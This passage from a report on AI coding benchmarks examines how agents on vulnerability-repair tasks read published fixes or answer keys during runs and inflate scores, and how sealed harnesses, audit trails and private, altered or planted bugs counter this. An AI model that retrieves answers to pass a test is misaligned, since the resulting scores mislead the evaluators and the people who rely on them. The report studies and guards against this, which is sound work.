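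The two measures can differ even more for other models. DataCurve found that Opus 4.6 had read the answer in over 12% of the reviewed runs, but Jain measured a drop of less than one point in its score. The two companies used different harnesses, which may explain the difference. Opus 4.6 may also have mostly looked up fixes for bugs it could have repaired anyway.

The same calculation isn't possible for Composer, because Jain didn't publish its share of retrieved fixes. But if sealing the harness removed only copied passes, the fall from 74.7% to 54.0% means Composer had retrieved at least 28% of its successful fixes.

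### What evaluators should publish

Readers can do this kind of calculation only if evaluators publish more than a single score. Le and colleagues propose a checklist of five things to include in every report on a vulnerability-patching benchmark:

- the exact prompts, including any instructions for particular tasks
- the tools the agent had and how much of the network it could reach
- where the source code came from, and what the evaluator removed from it
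- which tests decided whether a patch passed
- an analysis of the failed runs, sorted by the reason for failure

They also give seven broader guidelines. Evaluators should report scores with and without optional help such as a PoC, and report separately whether patches pass the developer's test and whether they stop the crash. Evaluators should also watch for hidden behaviour, such as Claude Code's safety checks, and distinguish harness faults from bad patches.

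The first three checklist items would show which ways of finding the fix were available. The last is less useful for detecting copying because it covers only failed runs, while most copied fixes pass. Evaluators would also need to examine successful runs, as CAISI and Jain did.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the builders did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the evaluator would publish a separate score for it. Ganhotra's example of a reader who needs this information is an engineering director who reorganises a team around a model because of its SWE-bench Verified score.

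AI developers already disclose some of the problem. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI added a note about evidence of memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote to its results for Claude Opus 4.7. Readers can tell from these notes that a score may be too high, but they can't estimate by how much. OpenAI also published the overall results of its benchmark audits without the labels for individual tasks, so other evaluators can't exclude the tasks it judged to be broken.

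Ganhotra would apply the same rule to private benchmarks, including CursorBench and an internal OpenAI test on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1%. Keeping the tasks private makes it harder for models to find the answers but prevents outsiders from checking the scores.

Copying depends on the harness and the model as well as the benchmark, so an audit trail for the benchmark alone isn't enough. Opus 4.8's scores on the same tasks differed by 14 points. Epoch AI publishes its network and history settings for SWE-bench Verified and a dated list of changes, so readers can at least see the conditions behind each score.

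CAISI also recommends publishing trajectories, or a representative subset of them. SWE-bench stores the trajectories of leaderboard submissions, so other people could look for affected runs after it was discovered that agents could read later commits. Evaluators with trade secrets or private tasks can instead publish their settings and explain how they checked for copying. Publishing everything is risky because a successful trajectory contains a working fix that later models may find online or be trained on. CAISI suggests releasing reference solutions only on request or protecting them from automated collection, and evaluators could do the same with trajectories.

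## Benchmarks built from recent, private or altered bugs

Sealed harnesses and audits both deal with fixes that are already public. Some benchmark builders instead try to use bugs that a model can't solve with a published fix. They collect bugs that developers fixed after a model's knowledge cutoff, buy code that was never public, or alter a known bug so that its published fix no longer works.

### Adding new bugs as developers disclose them

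In rolling collection, builders keep adding newly fixed bugs so that evaluators can test each new model on some it can't have seen in training. The main obstacle is the labour of rebuilding an old version of the program for every task. Lee and colleagues automated most of this work for SEC-bench Pro.

Their pipeline first collects reports from bug trackers and security advisories, and holds back any report that lacks a PoC or a link to the fix. A coding agent then compiles the program as it stood at the time and adjusts the build until the PoC produces the reported crash. The agent must save the actual crash output, so it can't simply declare success. A separate check runs the PoC several times on both the vulnerable and repaired versions. At least one run on the vulnerable version must produce the expected type of error, and no run on the repaired version may crash. To add another project,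 the builders describe its report sources, build instructions and crash types, and leave the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

Lee and colleagues collected 450 reports of fixed V8 security bugs and ended with only 103 tasks. The 104 SpiderMonkey tasks come partly from advisories going back to 2018. If those tasks were spread evenly over eight years, only six or seven would fall in the six months after a model's cutoff. The pipeline can add fresh bugs, but most of the current 344 tasks are probably not fresh for a recent model, and those that are would be too few for a reliable cutoff comparison.

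A benchmark of recent bugs also becomes outdated as new models are trained. A bug fixed in May is new to a model whose training data ends in April, but the next model's data may run to December and include the fix. Benchmark builders therefore have to keep replacing tasks. Scores from different dates then come from different bugs, so comparing an old model with a new one requires rerunning the old one on the current tasks.

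Rolling collection addresses training contamination but not runtime leakage. Every task in the pipeline has a published fix, because the final check needs one, so a model with web access can find the fix by searching even if the bug is absent from its training data. A benchmark built this way therefore needs a sealed harness as much as an older one does.

Bugs that nobody has fixed yet avoid both problems. While building and running SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues found two unknown vulnerabilities in V8, and their work on one bug they found earned a $20,000 bounty from Google. No agent could have copied a published fix for a vulnerability nobody knew about. But such discoveries can't replace a benchmark score, because nobody knows how many other bugs there were to find.

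### Restrictive licences and purchased code

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide their benchmark's 1,865 tasks into three sets with different levels of protection.

| Set | Tasks | Source | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects with copyleft licences | Neither |
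| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases bought from startups | Scores only |

A copyleft licence lets anyone use and change the code, but anyone who distributes a modified version must release it under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect this to discourage companies from training commercial models on the code, but companies could still train on it because it remains on GitHub. The licence also doesn't stop an agent from looking up a fix while it works, so CAIS still had to remove the repository history and block GitHub.

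The held-out set keeps the choice of tasks secret, but its projects and their fixes are public. It can help show whether a model was trained on the public task files, though the model could still have learned the held-out fixes from the projects' own source code. Only the commercial set has no published fixes.

Both the licences and the length of the patches may help explain why OpenAI's memory probe found less recall on the public set and no complete gold patch. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro excludes such small changes, and its gold patches average 107 lines across about four files. A model could remember the decisive lines of a patch that long without being able to reproduce all of it.

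#### How public the public set is

*AgentSeal*, a Hugging Face forum post about an audit tool of the same name, reports how much of the 731-task public set is available elsewhere.

| What the tool found | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Content that overlaps with the tool's own index of public code | 12 |
| Gold patch on the project's default branch, normally its current version | About 75% |
| Gold patch text in other repositories | 234 (32%) |
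| Hidden test code visible in the original pull request | 148 (20%) |

The last figure is probably too low, because Deng and colleagues took the tests from the projects' own commits. According to the post, 76 source repositories are probably in The Stack v2. That can't be the number of separate repositories, since the public set draws on only 11, but it may be the number of tasks.

*AgentSeal* warns that a patch's availability doesn't prove that a model was trained on it. The tool had no dates for the 234 patches it found in other repositories, so some copies may have appeared after a model's training cutoff. Some may come from evaluation projects that copied the benchmark. The 75% figure matters more, because anyone who copies those projects in their current form also copies the fixes, but it still doesn't show that any developer trained a model on them. The audit is good evidence that copyleft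 licences don't keep code from spreading.

### Comparing public and private scores

If models remember public fixes, they should do worse on private code. To test this, an evaluator has to give the agent the same turn and cost limits on both sets. GPT-5 at high effort solved 41.8% of the public tasks with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, but 25.9% with 50 turns and a $2 limit. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, compares scores on the private commercial code with public runs under the lower limits, so this report uses those runs.

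| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

Ignoring the limits makes the gap look far larger. The coding-tool company Morph lists Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% on the commercial set next to 42.7% on the public one, a difference of almost 34 points rather than 8.5.

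Every model in the table did worse on the commercial set. The drop for GPT-5 at high effort is too large to be explained by chance, but the drop for Opus 4.1 could be due to chance. Scale Labs concludes that private code gives a more realistic measure of how well models generalise. But the commercial tasks may be harder, in which case a model with no memory of either set could still score lower on them. They come from different projects, and on the public set some projects had success rates below 10% for every model, while on others certain models solved more than half the tasks. A startup's code may also have less documentation and more unusual conventions.

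Broken tasks are another possible explanation. OpenAI could read the public tasks, and it estimated that about 30% of them are broken. The main drawback of private code is that outsiders can't check the commercial set in the same way, so they don't know whether its tests reject more good patches.

Differences in how far models' scores fall are more informative than the average fall, since harder tasks should lower every model's score. Morph's September 2026 copy of the commercial leaderboard includes newer models run with the same harness on both sets. Muse Spark 1.1 fell 10.0 points, from 61.5% on the public set to 51.5% on the commercial set, and GPT-5.4 fell 15.7, from 59.1% to 43.4%. GPT-5.4 may have benefited more from prior exposure to the public projects, but the margin of error on the commercial set is as large as six points for some models, so the two falls may not really differ.

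#### Smaller private sets

Private code is also expensive to obtain, which keeps samples small. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark of ten tasks from codebases the company licensed from other businesses. In one, the agent has to repair a billing service so that each business on a platform charges the right tax. Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 38.8%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 33.8%.

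Each agent attempted every task eight times, so those scores correspond to 31 and 27 successes out of 80. The repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck within a task but not the effect of which tasks the company chose. Replacing a task that an agent never solves with one it always solves would raise its score by ten points. The scores also can't be compared with those on SWE-bench Pro, because the work, the instructions and the harnesses all differ.

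A benchmark can also use public code and keep only the answers private. *VEX-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can judge if known vulnerabilities in software components are exploitable in the programs that use them. The builders' security experts wrote the answers themselves and did not publish them, so agents can search the web for background without finding the answer key. This works for judgements about a program, but a repair task built from a public bug still has a published fix. Private answers are also harder for outsiders to check for mistakes.

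### Moving a known bug into different code

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from known vulnerabilities whose published fixes no longer fit the code. They reversed each developer patch to get a change that restores the vulnerability, then made that change in the newest version of the project where it could still be applied.

The original patch might still work at this point, so they also alter the code around it. They rename variables, rewrite loops, swap blocks and operands, and restructure some of the code, for example by moving a condition into a new function. Finally, they write a reference patch for the altered program by hand, leaving out any unrelated changes by the developers. This produced 213 tasks from 32 projects. By comparison, security experts wrote 63 artificial vulnerabilities by hand for the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for automated repair systems, at a much higher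 cost per task.

An agent can't paste the old patch into one of these programs, but it may still reuse the idea behind the fix. For example, a model that has memorized a fix that added a missing length check can write the same check with the new variable names.

Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the original crash in roughly 97% of tasks on both PatchBench and SEC-bench, so it evidently didn't need an exact copy of the published patch to pass that check. However, the two benchmarks contain different bugs, and scores this high leave little room for a difference to show. Running the same agent on the same bugs before and after they are altered would be a better test.

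*RustMizan* makes that kind of comparison for finding vulnerabilities, and its rewrites barely changed the models' scores. Its builders expect other researchers to generate new variants instead of reusing the published code, because released variants can end up in training data too. The sample is small, with only 42 vulnerabilities, because people had to prepare and check each one by hand. Average scores can also hide individual cases of recall. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro named a vulnerability's CVE identifier and cited line numbers from memory, neither of which were in its instructions.

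Altering code can lower scores for reasons other than memorisation. When *RustMizan* added misleading comments and names, the models' accuracy in finding the vulnerable lines fell by about 27%. A lower score on altered code is a sign of memorisation only if the altered code is as easy to understand as the original.

### Planting a new bug

A planted vulnerability has no published fix because it never existed in the original program. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) inserts new vulnerabilities into real open-source projects that already had a known one. The benchmark has 250 tasks in eight programming languages, 100 of them public and 150 held out. The agent is told what the system does and which threats to consider, but not what the vulnerability is, where it is or how many places need repair. Its only network access is to its model.

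The grading program checks that the patch blocks the attack and keeps the original features working. The builders also confirmed that it rejects the published fix for the project's original vulnerability. In benchmarks such as SWE-bench, by contrast, a copy of the published fix always passes.

| Agent's model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.2% | 67.0% |
| Muse Wonder | 64.8% | 67.0% |
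| Gemini 4 Argon | 67.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.8% | 64.5% |

Across all 11 agents, the average score was less than one point higher on the public tasks. This shows that the two sets are about equally hard, which SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial sets may not be. It doesn't show that the public tasks resist contamination, because the builders had only just released them. If later models improve only on the public tasks, training contamination will be a likely explanation.

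ZeroDayBench also inserts vulnerabilities into real projects and gives agents one of five levels of information about them. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count only 22 tasks, so each task accounts for about 4.5 percentage points of the score.

The main drawback of planted bugs is that they can be unrealistic. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), which used a language model to insert vulnerabilities, warns that the inserted code may differ in style from the code around it. An agent could then find the vulnerability by looking for the difference in style. The study also assumes that the original code had no vulnerabilities, so it penalizes a model for a false alarm when the model finds one that was already there. CWE-bench avoids this second problem because it grades the repair instead of a list of findings.

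*OpenAnt* (2026) cites research in which vulnerability detectors were on average 10.5% more accurate on synthetic datasets such as Juliet than on real-world ones. Juliet consists of small artificial programs, so the gap may be smaller for bugs planted in real projects.

Planting a bug in a well-known project also creates a new shortcut. An agent can download the original code and compare the two versions to find the planted change. Blocking the network prevents the download, but a model that has memorised the file may still notice the change.
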